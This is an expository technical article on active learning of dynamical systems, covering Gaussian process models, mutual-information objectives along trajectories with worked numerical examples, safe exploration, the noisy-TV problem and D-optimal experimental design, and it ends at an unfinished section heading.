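# Active learning of system dynamics by maximising mutual information along a trajectory, and its analysis in continuous state spaces

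## Learning unknown dynamics from data: models, uncertainty and information

Active learning of system dynamics means choosing experiments on a system so that a model of how it changes over time becomes accurate with as little data as possible. The system might be a robot arm, a car or a chemical reactor. The learner applies inputs, records the response, fits a model and uses the model to choose the next inputs. The subject draws on the statistical theory of experiments, machine learning, and system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models to recorded behaviour.

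Physics supplies equations of motion for many such systems, but the equations can leave out a good deal. Rasmussen and Williams (2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, chapter *Regression*) compare models that predict the torque needed for a given motion of a light, somewhat flexible hydraulic robot arm with seven joints. For one joint, a rigid-body physics model left a squared error of about 10% of the torque's variance, while a Gaussian process, a kind of statistical model used in much of this field, left about 1%. The physics model's parameters came from a larger data set, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, point out that an accurate learned model of the motion can be reused for many tasks, whereas methods that learn for a single task often have to start again when the task changes.

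### The system, and what it takes to sample it

Let time run in steps. At step t the system has a state x(t), the learner applies an input u(t), and the next state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

The unknown function f describes the dynamics. The disturbance w(t) is independent from step to step, and each component is normally distributed with mean zero and variance λ². A state-input pair z = (x, u) consists of a state and the input applied in it, and each observed transition gives one noisy sample of f at z.

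Take a pendulum: a rod on a pivot with a small motor. Its state is the angle from hanging and the angular velocity, and its input is the motor's torque, so z holds three numbers and f returns two. For a short time step Δ a textbook would give roughly

next angle = angle + Δ · velocity
next velocity = velocity + Δ · (−a sin(angle) − b · velocity + c · torque)

with constants a, b and c for gravity, friction and mass. The learner has neither the constants nor the formula. It has only transitions.

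If f were a function on a computer, the learner could evaluate it at 170 degrees with no velocity and no torque, and then at any other point. A real pendulum starts out hanging. If the motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, the learner has to swing it back and forth to reach 170 degrees, collecting samples on the way whether or not they are useful. To plan the swing, it also has to predict the motion using dynamics it is still learning.

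*Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) contrasts this with the sensor placement problem, in which an experimenter chooses locations for a fixed number of sensors and every candidate location is available. The paper also compares methods in simulation, starting a pendulum from rest, giving each method the same number of samples, and measuring the share of a region of states that the pendulum visited. A standard test signal that switches the torque pseudorandomly between two values covered 22% of the region. A method that looked one step ahead for the most uncertain next sample covered only 10.5%. A method that planned 15 steps ahead through its current model, and replanned at every step, covered 46%, and its final prediction error was about a quarter of the test signal's. On this system, seeking uncertain states worked better than the test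 signal only when the learner also planned how to reach them.

Experiments can be episodic or a single continuing run, and the difference will matter for the guarantees. In the episodic format, which Sukhija and colleagues use, the learner runs a policy (a rule that picks the input from the state) for a horizon of T steps, updates its model, and starts the next episode from a reset. In a continuing run, the system is never reset, so each new plan starts from the state the system has reached, as in the method that replans at every step. The learner must then steer the system out of any hard-to-leave region it has driven it into.

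### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Formally it is a collection of random variables, here the values of f at all the points z, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(z, z′) fixes how strongly the values at two points move together. A common choice is the squared exponential,

k(z, z′) = exp(−½ |z − z′|²)

which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The unit of distance here is the length-scale, roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. A system with several state components usually gets one GP per component.

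Suppose the learner has seen n transitions at points z₁, …, zₙ, and let y be the list of values it observed for one component. With a prior mean of zero, the updated distribution at any point z is normal, with mean and variance

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ y
σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

Here Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, kₙ(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each data point, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μₙ is the prediction, and the standard deviation σₙ(z) is the model uncertainty.

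The second formula does not contain y, so the variance depends on where the learner took data and not on what it observed there, such as whether the pendulum sped up or slowed down. With one data point, k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.1, the formula reduces to 1 − k(z, z₁)²/1.01. At the data point itself, the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.10. One length-scale away it is still 0.80, and three length-scales away the observation makes practically no difference.

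This lets a learner plan, because it can calculate how much a sample would reduce its uncertainty before taking it. In sensor placement, it can choose every location in advance if the kernel's settings stay fixed, as Buisson-Fenet (2020) explains in *Actively Learning Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes*. In practice, people tune length-scales to the data, which makes the choice of locations depend on the observed values again. Planning is harder in a dynamical system because the observed value x(t+1) is also part of the next sampling point, so the learner cannot tell exactly where its later samples will fall until it has seen the earlier ones.

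Repeated sampling reduces only one of the two sorts of uncertainty in these formulas. If the learner samples one point m times, the model variance there falls to λ²/(m + λ²), which approaches zero as m grows, while the noise variance stays at λ². After a thousand identical pushes, the learner will know the pendulum's average response to that push very precisely, but individual responses will vary as widely as before.

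### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a random quantity is. For a normal variable with variance s² it equals ½ ln(2πe s²), in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Between the dynamics and a set of observations y it is

I(f; y) = H(y) − H(y | f)

that is, the entropy of the observations minus the entropy they would still have if f were known. That remainder is pure noise, and subtracting it is the reason for using mutual information at all. A learner that went after unpredictable outcomes as such would get stuck wherever the noise was largest. (When the noise is the same everywhere, as here, ranking single points by entropy, by model uncertainty or by mutual information gives the same order, and Buisson-Fenet works with entropy for that reason.)

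For one observation of one component at z, the reading has variance σₙ²(z) + λ² before f is known and λ² after, so

I = ½ ln(1 + σₙ²(z)/λ²)

In the example above, the first sample gives ½ ln 101, or 2.3 nats, of information. A second sample at the same point gives 0.34 nats and a third gives 0.20. For n points fixed in advance, the total information is ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ²), which accounts for the overlap between neighbouring samples. The calculation needs more care for a trajectory, because its points can't be fixed in advance.

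### What the guarantees take for granted

So far σₙ is just a number that comes out of a kernel. If the kernel suits the system badly, σₙ can be small where the prediction is far off. The theory therefore asks for a calibrated model. In the definition that Sukhija and colleagues use, there must be a confidence multiplier βₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − μₙ(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for every component of f, at every z and after every update n. The word "every" matters. A planner searches through possible trajectories for extreme ones, and if the band failed at one point in twenty, the search could well end up at exactly those points.

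No method can deliver such a band for arbitrary functions. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, get one by assuming that the unknown function belongs to the kernel's own function space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), and each has a norm

‖g‖ₖ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

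which measures complexity. A single bump of height 3 under the kernel above has norm 3. A function with sharp turns inside one length-scale needs large weights of opposite sign, and its norm is much bigger. The assumption is a bound, ‖g‖ₖ ≤ B, and its purpose is to rule out surprises between data points. Koller and colleagues apply it to the gap between f and a rough physics model, and obtain the multiplier

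βₙ = B + 4λ √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γₙ, the information capacity, is the most information that any n observations could give. With B = 2, λ = 0.1, γₙ = 20 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 4 standard deviations. The multiplier grows as data accumulate, which looks odd, but the width of the band is βₙσₙ, and what counts is whether σₙ falls faster than βₙ rises.

The weakness is that the norm bound B must be chosen beforehand, and no finite amount of data can confirm it. Bayesian analyses avoid B by assuming that f is a random draw from the GP. This is a different assumption rather than a weaker one, since a draw from a GP with the squared exponential kernel has infinite norm with probability one.

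The other standing assumption is Lipschitz continuity, meaning that |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L |z − z′| for some constant L. For the squared exponential kernel, this follows from the norm bound. Two values of a function with norm at most B differ by at most B √(2 − 2k(z, z′)), which is at most B |z − z′|, so each component satisfies the condition with L = B. Multi-step prediction needs this assumption to limit how much errors compound. If a model misplaces the pendulum by 0.01 after one step and L is 1.2, then under the same torques that error alone can grow to 0.38 after twenty more steps. Sukhija and colleagues also assume that the model uncertainty and the policies are Lipschitz continuous, so that a small error in the predicted state leads to only a small error in the predicted information gain of a plan.

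### Constraints that hold while the learning goes on

Safe learning requires constraints to hold during learning as well as after it. Suppose a cable limits the pendulum to 60 degrees either side of hanging straight down. In a simulator, a learner can break the cable repeatedly as long as its final controller respects the limit, but on the real machine it must stay within the limit from the first step of the first experiment.

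Koller and colleagues call a system δ-safe under a controller if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its state and input stay within their limits at all time steps. This condition is strict because the probability applies to all time steps together. A controller with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step would get through a thousand steps without one only about four times in 100,000. Nobody can meet such a condition without any prior knowledge of the system, so they also assume a backup controller that keeps the system inside some small region where it is already safe. For the pendulum, this could be a controller that keeps the rod close to hanging straight down.

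### Where the ideas come from

The measure of information comes from *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956), which applies Shannon's entropy, from communication theory, to experiments. A prior distribution represents what the experimenter believes beforehand. Lindley considered experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

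*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (Pronzato, 2008) shows how much the choice of experiment can matter with a small example, in which eight objects are weighed on a two-pan balance with a random error. Weighing them one at a time takes eight weighings. Putting all eight on the balance every time, in eight well-chosen arrangements over the two pans, takes the same number of weighings but cuts the variance of each estimate by a factor of eight. One-at-a-time weighing would need 64 measurements to match it.

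Control engineers took up the idea around 1970, according to the survey *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification* (Gevers, Bombois and colleagues). They mostly studied linear systems with a finite number of unknown parameters, and judged an input signal by its Fisher information matrix, whose inverse is a lower bound on the covariance of any unbiased estimate. A D-optimal input, for instance, maximises the determinant of that matrix. When input power was limited, a sum of finitely many sine waves was always enough to achieve the optimum. But the best input depends on the system being identified. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) gives the simplest case, a first-order linear system with unknown time constant τ, for which the optimal experiment is a single sine wave at frequency 1/τ.

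One way around this was to put a prior on the parameters. *Optimal Experiment Design for Dynamic System Identification* (Payne, 1974) took this Bayesian approach, with an information measure as one possible design criterion. *On the Design of Optimal Input Signals in System Identification* (Lopez-Toledo and Athans, 1974) found that optimal inputs were easy to compute if they were deterministic, but not if they reacted to the observations.

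Not all of the classical theory carries over to GPs. Pronzato notes that optimal designs for parametric models concentrate their samples at a few points, because a few points determine all the parameters. A nonparametric model such as a GP predicts well only if the samples spread over the whole space, so a pendulum has to visit all of its state space.

The other ancestor is dual control. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea that a controller of an uncertain system has two jobs. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes them as directing the state towards the objective and probing the process to improve later control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) adds that the controller should also act cautiously when its model is uncertain.

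Controlling a system and learning its parameters can conflict. Take the system y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) plus noise, where the aim is to hold y at zero. The best input is u = −(a/b)·y, which makes the predictable part of every observation zero. The same input would also do this if the parameters were 2a and 2b, so a and b cannot be recovered from data collected under perfect control. Pronzato shows that the same happens for a whole family of such regulators, and that the usual remedy is to add deliberate disturbances. An optimal dual controller would balance control and learning by accounting for the value of the future observations each input leads to. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report that this problem is practically unsolvable in most cases, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) still describes it as intractable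 in general.

Active learning of dynamics avoids part of the difficulty of dual control because the learner has no target to steer towards. Its only aim is Lindley's, to gain knowledge, so it can maximise information. But it still selects its data only indirectly, through the inputs it applies, a problem that *Dual Control with Active Learning using Gaussian Process Regression* (2011) singled out when it combined GPs, entropy and dual control.

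## How much a trajectory tells about the dynamics

The formula ½ ln(1 + σₙ²(z)/λ²) gives the information in one observation. To compare experiments, a learner needs the information in a whole trajectory, which is harder to calculate because neighbouring samples provide overlapping information and each outcome affects where the next sample falls. The overlap is the easier problem, and we can study it separately by fixing the sample points in advance.

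### Fixed sample points

Take one component of f and T points z₁, …, z_T. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the values of f at these points, given the n transitions the learner already has. (With no data, K holds the plain kernel values.) The T observations then have a joint normal distribution with covariance K + λ²I. A normal vector with covariance C has entropy ½ ln det(2πe C). If f were known, only the noise would remain, with covariance λ²I, so the information gain is

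I = ½ ln det(K + λ²I) − ½ ln det(λ²I) = ½ ln det(I + K/λ²)

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) builds on this formula to analyse searches for the maximum of an unknown function, such as the search for the warmest spot in a building with temperature sensors. When the points are uncorrelated, K is diagonal, so the determinant is a product and the gains from the single points add up. Any correlation makes the determinant, and so the total gain, smaller.

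The chain rule of information splits the same number into one term per step. Given the earlier observations, the t-th one has variance σ²(z_t) + λ², with σ updated to include them. Hence

I = Σ ½ ln(1 + σ²ₙ₊ₜ₋₁(z_t)/λ²), summed over t = 1, …, T

For fixed points, the learner can work out every term in advance, as in sensor placement.

A two-sample example shows how much information is lost to overlap. The learner starts with no data and takes two samples a distance d apart, with kernel exp(−d²/2) and noise variance λ² = 0.1 (ten times that of the earlier example). The first sample provides ½ ln 11 = 1.20 nats whatever the value of d, and leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1 at the second point.

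| Distance d | Variance left at the second point | Gain from the second sample | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

The second row is typical of a physical system. A pendulum observed many times a second moves only a fraction of a length-scale between observations, so two consecutive samples give little more information about the dynamics than two samples at the same point.

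### Keeping the uncertainty fixed along the path

Updating σ is easy for two points but awkward for a planner. The information available at step 10 depends on the states visited in steps 1 to 9, so an exact planner has to track the whole posterior distribution along with the physical state. In the simulated example in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow, 2026), the physical state has two variables, while the posterior is a mean and a covariance for 150 unknown weights.

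A common shortcut keeps σ as it was before the trajectory began:

S = Σ ½ ln(1 + σₙ²(z_t)/λ²)

Each term now depends only on the current state and input, so a standard optimal-control solver can use S as its reward. OPAX, the exploration algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues, plans with S summed over the components of the state.

S is never smaller than the true gain. For a GP this follows from the chain rule, because extra data never increase the variance. The first lemma of Sukhija and colleagues covers a wider class of models, including Bayesian neural networks. First, the normal distribution has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so the log-determinant formula is an upper bound even when the predictions are not normal. Second, by Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, and that product gives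 S. For a GP the first step is exact, so the whole gap comes from the second, which ignores the correlations between samples.

In the two-sample example, S is 2.40 nats at every distance. This is correct at d = 3 but 0.88 nats too high at d = 0. The excess can be much larger for longer trajectories. Fifteen visits to a single point with variance 1 give ½ ln 151 = 2.51 nats of information, but S is 18.0 nats.

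The error is limited, though, because a trajectory yields at least as much information as its most informative sample, and that sample yields at least the average term. The true gain is therefore at least S/T, so S and the true gain go to zero together. They also get closer as learning proceeds. Once the variance at a point has fallen to 0.001, fifteen more visits yield 0.070 nats, while S is 0.075.

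The looseness of the bound S matters because it can put trajectories in the wrong order. Suppose one trajectory visits a single point of variance 1 twice, and another visits two uncorrelated points of variance 0.9. S is 2.40 for the first and 2.30 for the second, but the true gains are 1.52 and 2.30, so a learner that maximises S picks the less informative trajectory. Over a long horizon, maximising S favours travelling to the most uncertain reachable state and staying there, for the same reason. Frequent model updates limit the damage, because the variance at that state drops sharply once the model includes the new data, and the next plan goes elsewhere.

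Buisson-Fenet and colleagues also hold the model fixed while they plan, and point out that the sum they maximise is only an upper bound on the entropy accumulated along the path. They sum the entropy of f itself, ½ ln(2πe σₙ²), with no noise term. This ranks single points in the same order as information gain, but it can rank paths differently. Suppose one path has two steps with variances 1 and 0.001, and another has two steps with variance 0.05 each. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for both, the entropies sum to −3.45 for the first path and −3.00 for the second, so the second ranks higher. But with λ² = 0.1, the first path gives 1.20 nats of information and the second gives 0.41. The logarithm of the variance falls without limit as the variance approaches zero, so a single familiar step can cancel out a very informative one. A pendulum has to swing through familiar low positions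 to reach the top, so the choice of sum could matter there.

### Sample points that depend on the dynamics

The sample points on a real trajectory are random, and their distribution depends on the unknown f. Speaking of the information in a trajectory may even seem circular, since anyone who knew its points would already have the observations.

The chain rule gets around this. At step t the learner knows everything that has happened so far, and its policy turns the current state into an input, so it knows z_t exactly. Only f(z_t) and the noise are still unknown, and the expected gain from the step is the same expression as before. Adding up the steps and averaging over everything that might happen gives

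I(f; trajectory) = E[Σ ½ ln(1 + σ²ₙ₊ₜ₋₁(z_t)/λ²)] = E[½ ln det(I + K/λ²)]

where K now belongs to the points of each possible trajectory. Arbelaiz and colleagues derive the same kind of step-by-step sum for any policy that uses only what the learner knows at the time. The bound S holds on every path, so its average is also an upper bound on the average gain.

The average matters because a plan's most likely outcome can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose the learner samples the pendulum once and then swings it towards the top. Depending on the unknown friction, the pendulum either falls back to where the first sample was taken or goes over the top and ends up three length-scales away. Ignoring the samples in between, the gain is 1.52 nats if it falls back and 2.40 nats if it goes over. If both are equally likely, the expected gain is 1.96 nats. A planner that followed only the average prediction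 would put the second sample 1.5 length-scales away, where the pendulum never ends up, and would compute a gain of 2.35 nats.

The literature uses two averages. The objective of Sukhija and colleagues averages over the noise alone, with the system following the true f. This is the natural quantity for judging a policy afterwards, but the learner cannot calculate it without knowing f. Arbelaiz and colleagues average over both the noise and the learner's uncertainty about f. For each candidate sequence of inputs, they simulate 100 trajectories by combining ten sets of weights drawn from the posterior with ten noise sequences. They then calculate the gain on each trajectory with an exact formula. Without the formula, they would need a second layer of simulation inside the first to estimate the information.

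A learner usually gets more than one trajectory, so ideally it would maximise the information from all its episodes together. Sukhija and colleagues note that planning over a whole sequence of policies is hard even when the dynamics are known, so they maximise the expected information gain from only the next episode, given the data so far.

Every step of a trajectory gives information about the dynamics, including the steps on the way to a target. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues tried a method that ignores the information gained on the way. It looks for the most uncertain state-input pair anywhere, then works out inputs to drive the system there. On the pendulum, it covered less than half as much of the region of interest as the method that plans the whole path, and its final prediction error was about four times as large. Ignoring the samples on the way explains only part of that difference,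 because the method also picks targets that the system may fail to reach. On a simulated unicycle, the two methods did about equally well.

### Other scores, and a region of pure noise

Many exploration methods reward the learner for a quantity that is easier to compute than information gain. Some use prediction error, the distance between what the model predicted and what happened. Others use novelty, which is high where the learner has rarely been, or total predictive variance, which is the sum of model uncertainty and noise, σₙ² + λ². These scores differ from information gain mainly in how they treat noise.

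The standard test case is the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent finds a screen showing static and keeps watching because every image is a surprise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a screen that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. In both cases the images contain nothing to learn. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the problem by splitting the entropy of the next observation into the information gain and the entropy that would remain even if the unknown quantity were known. A source of noise has a lot of this remaining entropy and provides little information gain.

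In a numerical version, f has variance 1 at each of two points, and its values there are uncorrelated. The noise variance is 10 at the noisy point and 0.1 at the quiet point, and the learner knows both. The table gives the score of one more sample, with 1/√(visits + 1) as the measure of novelty.

| Score | Noisy, unvisited | Quiet, unvisited | Noisy, after 100 visits | Quiet, after 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
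| Expected squared prediction error | 11 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| Total predictive variance | 11 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| Novelty | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model variance | 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.048 | 1.20 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |

A learner that seeks prediction error goes to the noisy point and never leaves, because its score there cannot fall below 10. A learner that seeks total predictive variance also stays there, because this variance equals the expected squared error whenever the model's beliefs are right. Novelty does not depend on noise, so a learner that seeks it divides its visits equally between the noisy point and the other one.

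Information gain starts 25 times higher at the quiet point than at the noisy one. After 100 visits to each, the two gains are nearly equal, although the model is still ten times less certain about f at the noisy point (a standard deviation of 0.30 against 0.03). More remains to be learned there, but noise makes each sample less informative, and the gain depends on the ratio of the model's variance for f to the noise variance. If the learner already knew f exactly at the noisy point, the gain there would be zero.

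Rewarding model variance alone, as some methods do, also doesn't trap the agent permanently, because the variance falls towards zero everywhere. Sukhija and colleagues ran their algorithm with both rewards and found that they performed similarly. They add that the logarithmic form extends naturally to systems whose noise varies from place to place, because it measures model uncertainty relative to noise.

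In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) ran the noise test as an experiment. In one half of a 30-by-30 grid, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, which a neural network can learn to predict. In the other half, the simulator redraws the pixels at random on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The final measure is the network's error in the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

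The agent that sought prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. Its final error was 7.11, while predicting one half for every pixel gives 7.07, so the network had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. An agent that moved at random reached 2.35, helped by a grid without obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang's method, which subtracts from the current error an estimate of the error that will remain after training, reached 1.86. It reached 1.74 when given the true noise level in place of the estimate.

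Rewarding novelty gave mixed results. An agent rewarded for reaching rarely visited cells ended at 5.59, far worse than random movement. Equal attention to both halves cannot explain this, since the random agent also spent more than half of its late steps on the noisy side. Details of the training may be responsible. A novelty bonus computed by a neural network from the agent's position did much better, at 2.22, but the same bonus computed from the pixels failed almost completely, at 6.84. The comparison covered only rewards that need a single model and included no agent that sought information gain. It therefore confirms the trap for prediction error, but only the calculation above supports the claim that information gain avoids it.

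That calculation also relied on the learner knowing how noisy each point is. Hou and colleagues describe separating noise from model uncertainty as extremely challenging. Most methods need either strong assumptions about the states or a great deal of data, and noise dominates the exploration until they have that data. A GP with a fixed kernel is partly protected even when its noise variance is wrong, because its model variance still falls with every visit. The learner therefore moves on eventually, though perhaps too early or too late. This protection weakens if the learner keeps refitting the kernel, because it can then mistake noise for a rapidly changing function, which always looks unexplored.

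An agent that maximises information gain can also get stuck if the information is about the wrong thing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. Every throw provides ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information about the state of the world, which is the face that lands up, so an agent seeking this information could keep throwing forever. Information about the die's dynamics runs out, because each throw provides less information about the odds than the one before. The learner here seeks information about the dynamics, because f is the unknown.

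For large neural networks, the exact information gain usually can't be computed. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats it as the theoretical ideal and judges easier-to-compute rewards by how closely they approximate it. One such reward is learning progress, the fall in prediction error after a model update. Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the likelihood, that their version is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Their version compares the new error with the previous model's expected error. If it used the old error on a single sample instead, the reward could be negative even when the model had learned something. The cruder form, which uses single samples, finished at 2.94 on Bhaskara and Wang's grid, again behind random movement.

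### The link to D-optimal design

For models that are linear in their unknown parameters, maximising information gain is the same as choosing a D-optimal experiment. Such a model has the form f(z) = φ(z)ᵀw, where φ(z) is a list of known functions, called features, and w is the list of unknown weights. The features can be nonlinear. For example, if the learner knew the textbook formula for the pendulum but not its constants a, b and c, the change in velocity would be linear in those constants, with features −Δ sin(angle), −Δ · velocity and Δ · torque.

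Give w a normal prior with precision matrix Λ₀, the inverse of its covariance. Each sample adds a term to the precision:

Λ_T = Λ₀ + (1/λ²) Σ φ(z_t) φ(z_t)ᵀ

The information gain is the fall in the entropy of w,

I = ½ ln det Λ_T − ½ ln det Λ₀

The last term does not depend on the experiment, so the best experiment is the one with the largest det Λ_T. The sum in Λ_T, including the factor 1/λ², is the Fisher information matrix. With a weak prior, the learner is maximising the determinant of this matrix, which is the classical D-criterion. With a stronger prior, it is maximising the Bayesian version of the D-criterion. The GP formula gives the same value if the kernel is k(z, z′) = φ(z)ᵀ Λ₀⁻¹ φ(z′), because det(I + AB) = det(I + BA). Geometrically, the region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid, and a gain of I nats shrinks its volume by a factor of e^I.

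An example is the system y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) plus noise of variance λ² = 0.1, with independent standard normal priors on a and b. The features are the state and the input. One sample at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) give Λ_T = 11 I, with determinant 121 and a gain of 2.40 nats. Two samples at (0.71, −0.71) give a determinant of 21 and a gain of 1.52 nats. These figures match those for distant points and for a repeated point in the two-sample example, but here the gain depends on the angle between the feature vectors instead of the distance between the points.

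This also shows why perfect control reveals so little about the dynamics. The ideal regulator u = −(a/b)·y puts every sample (y, u) on one line through the origin, so the determinant of the Fisher information stays at zero however long the experiment runs. The information gain keeps growing slowly, but all of it concerns a single combination of a and b.

When the trajectory is random, the learner has to take the logarithm of the determinant for each possible trajectory and then average, because averaging the precision matrices first overstates the gain. Suppose that, with equal probability, both samples fall at (1, 0) or both fall at (0, 1). The gain is 1.52 nats in either case, but the average precision matrix is 11 I, which would give 2.40 nats.

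Feature models of this kind are common in active learning of dynamics. Arbelaiz and colleagues use 75 random features that stay fixed during learning. They cite an earlier method, FLEX, that picks inputs greedily by the D-criterion. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), Lew, Sharma and colleagues train a neural network beforehand to supply the features, then update only its last layer on the real system.

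The determinant measures the volume of the remaining uncertainty, which can shrink a great deal while one direction stays as uncertain as before. Information gain has the same weakness. In the example, two samples at (10, 0) give 3.80 nats of information, more than the 2.40 from (1, 0) and (0, 1), but leave b completely unknown, so they are the wrong choice if the learner later has to predict the effect of inputs. For this reason, Arbelaiz and colleagues score a trajectory by how much it reveals about predictions in a chosen region rather than about the weights.

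## Information about what: the whole model, a region or a task

How informative a trajectory is depends on what the information is about. If the learner in the linear example only needs b, the samples at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the better choice despite giving less information in total, because they give 1.20 nats about b and the two at (10, 0) give none.

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three rules for choosing measurements, each from a different choice of what to learn about. All three assume that the model can represent the true function, and MacKay thought this might prove to be their main weakness.

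### Four targets

Y denotes the observations from a planned trajectory, and every quantity is conditional on the data already collected. The information gain about a target Q is I(Q; Y) = H(Q) − H(Q | Y), the expected reduction in the entropy of Q. Work on learning dynamics mostly uses four targets.

| Target | Information gain | What the learner has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The whole function f, or its weights w | I(f; Y) = I(w; Y) | Nothing more |
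| f over a region R, taken jointly | I(f_R; Y) | The region |
| Predictions at points z₁, …, z_m | Σ ρᵢ I(f(zᵢ); Y) | The points and their importance ρᵢ |
| The best trajectory τ* for a task | I(τ*; Y) | The task's reward and starting states |

The function and its weights count as one target because the observations depend on the weights only through f. The weights can still matter in themselves when they have a physical meaning. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a robot that uses Fisher information to explore and learn physics parameters. The robot stops exploring once the total variance of the parameters and the prediction error of a learned dynamics model are both below set thresholds.

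A trajectory never gives more information about part of f than about all of f, but it can give far less. With the squared exponential kernel and noise variance 0.1, as before, one sample gives 1.20 nats about f wherever it falls. If only the value f(0) matters, the sample gives 1.20 nats about it when taken at 0, 0.20 nats when taken one length-scale away and 0.00006 nats when taken three length-scales away.

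*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A learner must predict a function f at inputs between 0 and 1, but it takes M samples at inputs M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information about f goes to infinity and the information about the predictions goes to zero. With M = 10 and the paper's noise variance of 1, the learner collects about 3.5 nats, of which less than 10⁻⁷⁰ nats concerns any single prediction it must make. The paper also reports a practical version of the problem in classification, where a learner that selected examples for information about parameters became less accurate when given a larger pool, because a larger pool contains more obscure examples.

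### Why the most uncertain points lie at the edge

If the noise is the same everywhere, maximising information about f means choosing the samples whose joint outcome is least predictable. Samples far apart are the hardest to predict from one another, so the best set tends to spread out to the border of the domain. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) reports this for temperature sensors in a laboratory. A sensor provides information about the area around it, so a sensor on the border wastes some of that information on space outside the room. *Adaptive Local Kernels Formulation of Mutual Information* (2021) raises the same objection in choosing which buildings to inspect after an earthquake.

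A small calculation shows the size of the effect. The domain is an interval four length-scales long, the kernel and noise are the same as before, and the learner takes two samples.

| Samples at | Information about f (nats) | Average variance left over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 (the ends) | 2.398 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.390 | 0.28 |

Sampling at the ends gives more information by less than 0.01 nats, but leaves the average variance more than twice as high. On a bounded interval the waste is temporary, since the next sample would go to the middle. It lasts longer when z has many components, because most of a high-dimensional box is close to its border. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and "close" means within 0.1 of either end, the border region takes up 49% of the volume for the pendulum's three coordinates and 99% for the 21 coordinates of a seven-joint arm with an angle,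 a velocity and a torque per joint.

The remedy that Krause and colleagues adopted is to maximise the mutual information between the sensed locations and the *unsensed* ones. When a learner adds a location y to a set A, this quantity rises by

H(y | A) − H(y | all other unsensed locations)

The first term is large where the existing sensors predict badly. The subtracted term is small where the surroundings would predict y well, as at a central location with neighbours on every side. Finding the best set is NP-complete, but adding the best location one at a time achieves at least about 63% of the optimum if the grid of locations is fine enough. In a small test with up to five sensors, this method fell at most 5% short of the optimum. The guarantee relies on a free choice among locations, which a moving system does not have.

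Another common remedy is to minimise the predictive variance averaged over a region or the whole domain. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* presents this approach alongside maximising information.

Restricting the target to a region R still leaves the learner seeking the highest variance inside R, because a sample there gives the same joint information about f over R as about f at the sampled point. Averaging the information about separate predictions can rank samples differently. Suppose the target consists of ten points so close together that f is practically equal at all of them, and one distant point. A sample in the cluster and a sample at the distant point each give 1.20 nats of joint information. Averaged over the eleven predictions, the gains are 1.09 nats in the cluster and 0.11 at the distant point. The average is the better score if the points represent how often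 the learner will need each prediction. Otherwise, it can give too little weight to an isolated point that matters.

### Steering a system to learn about a region

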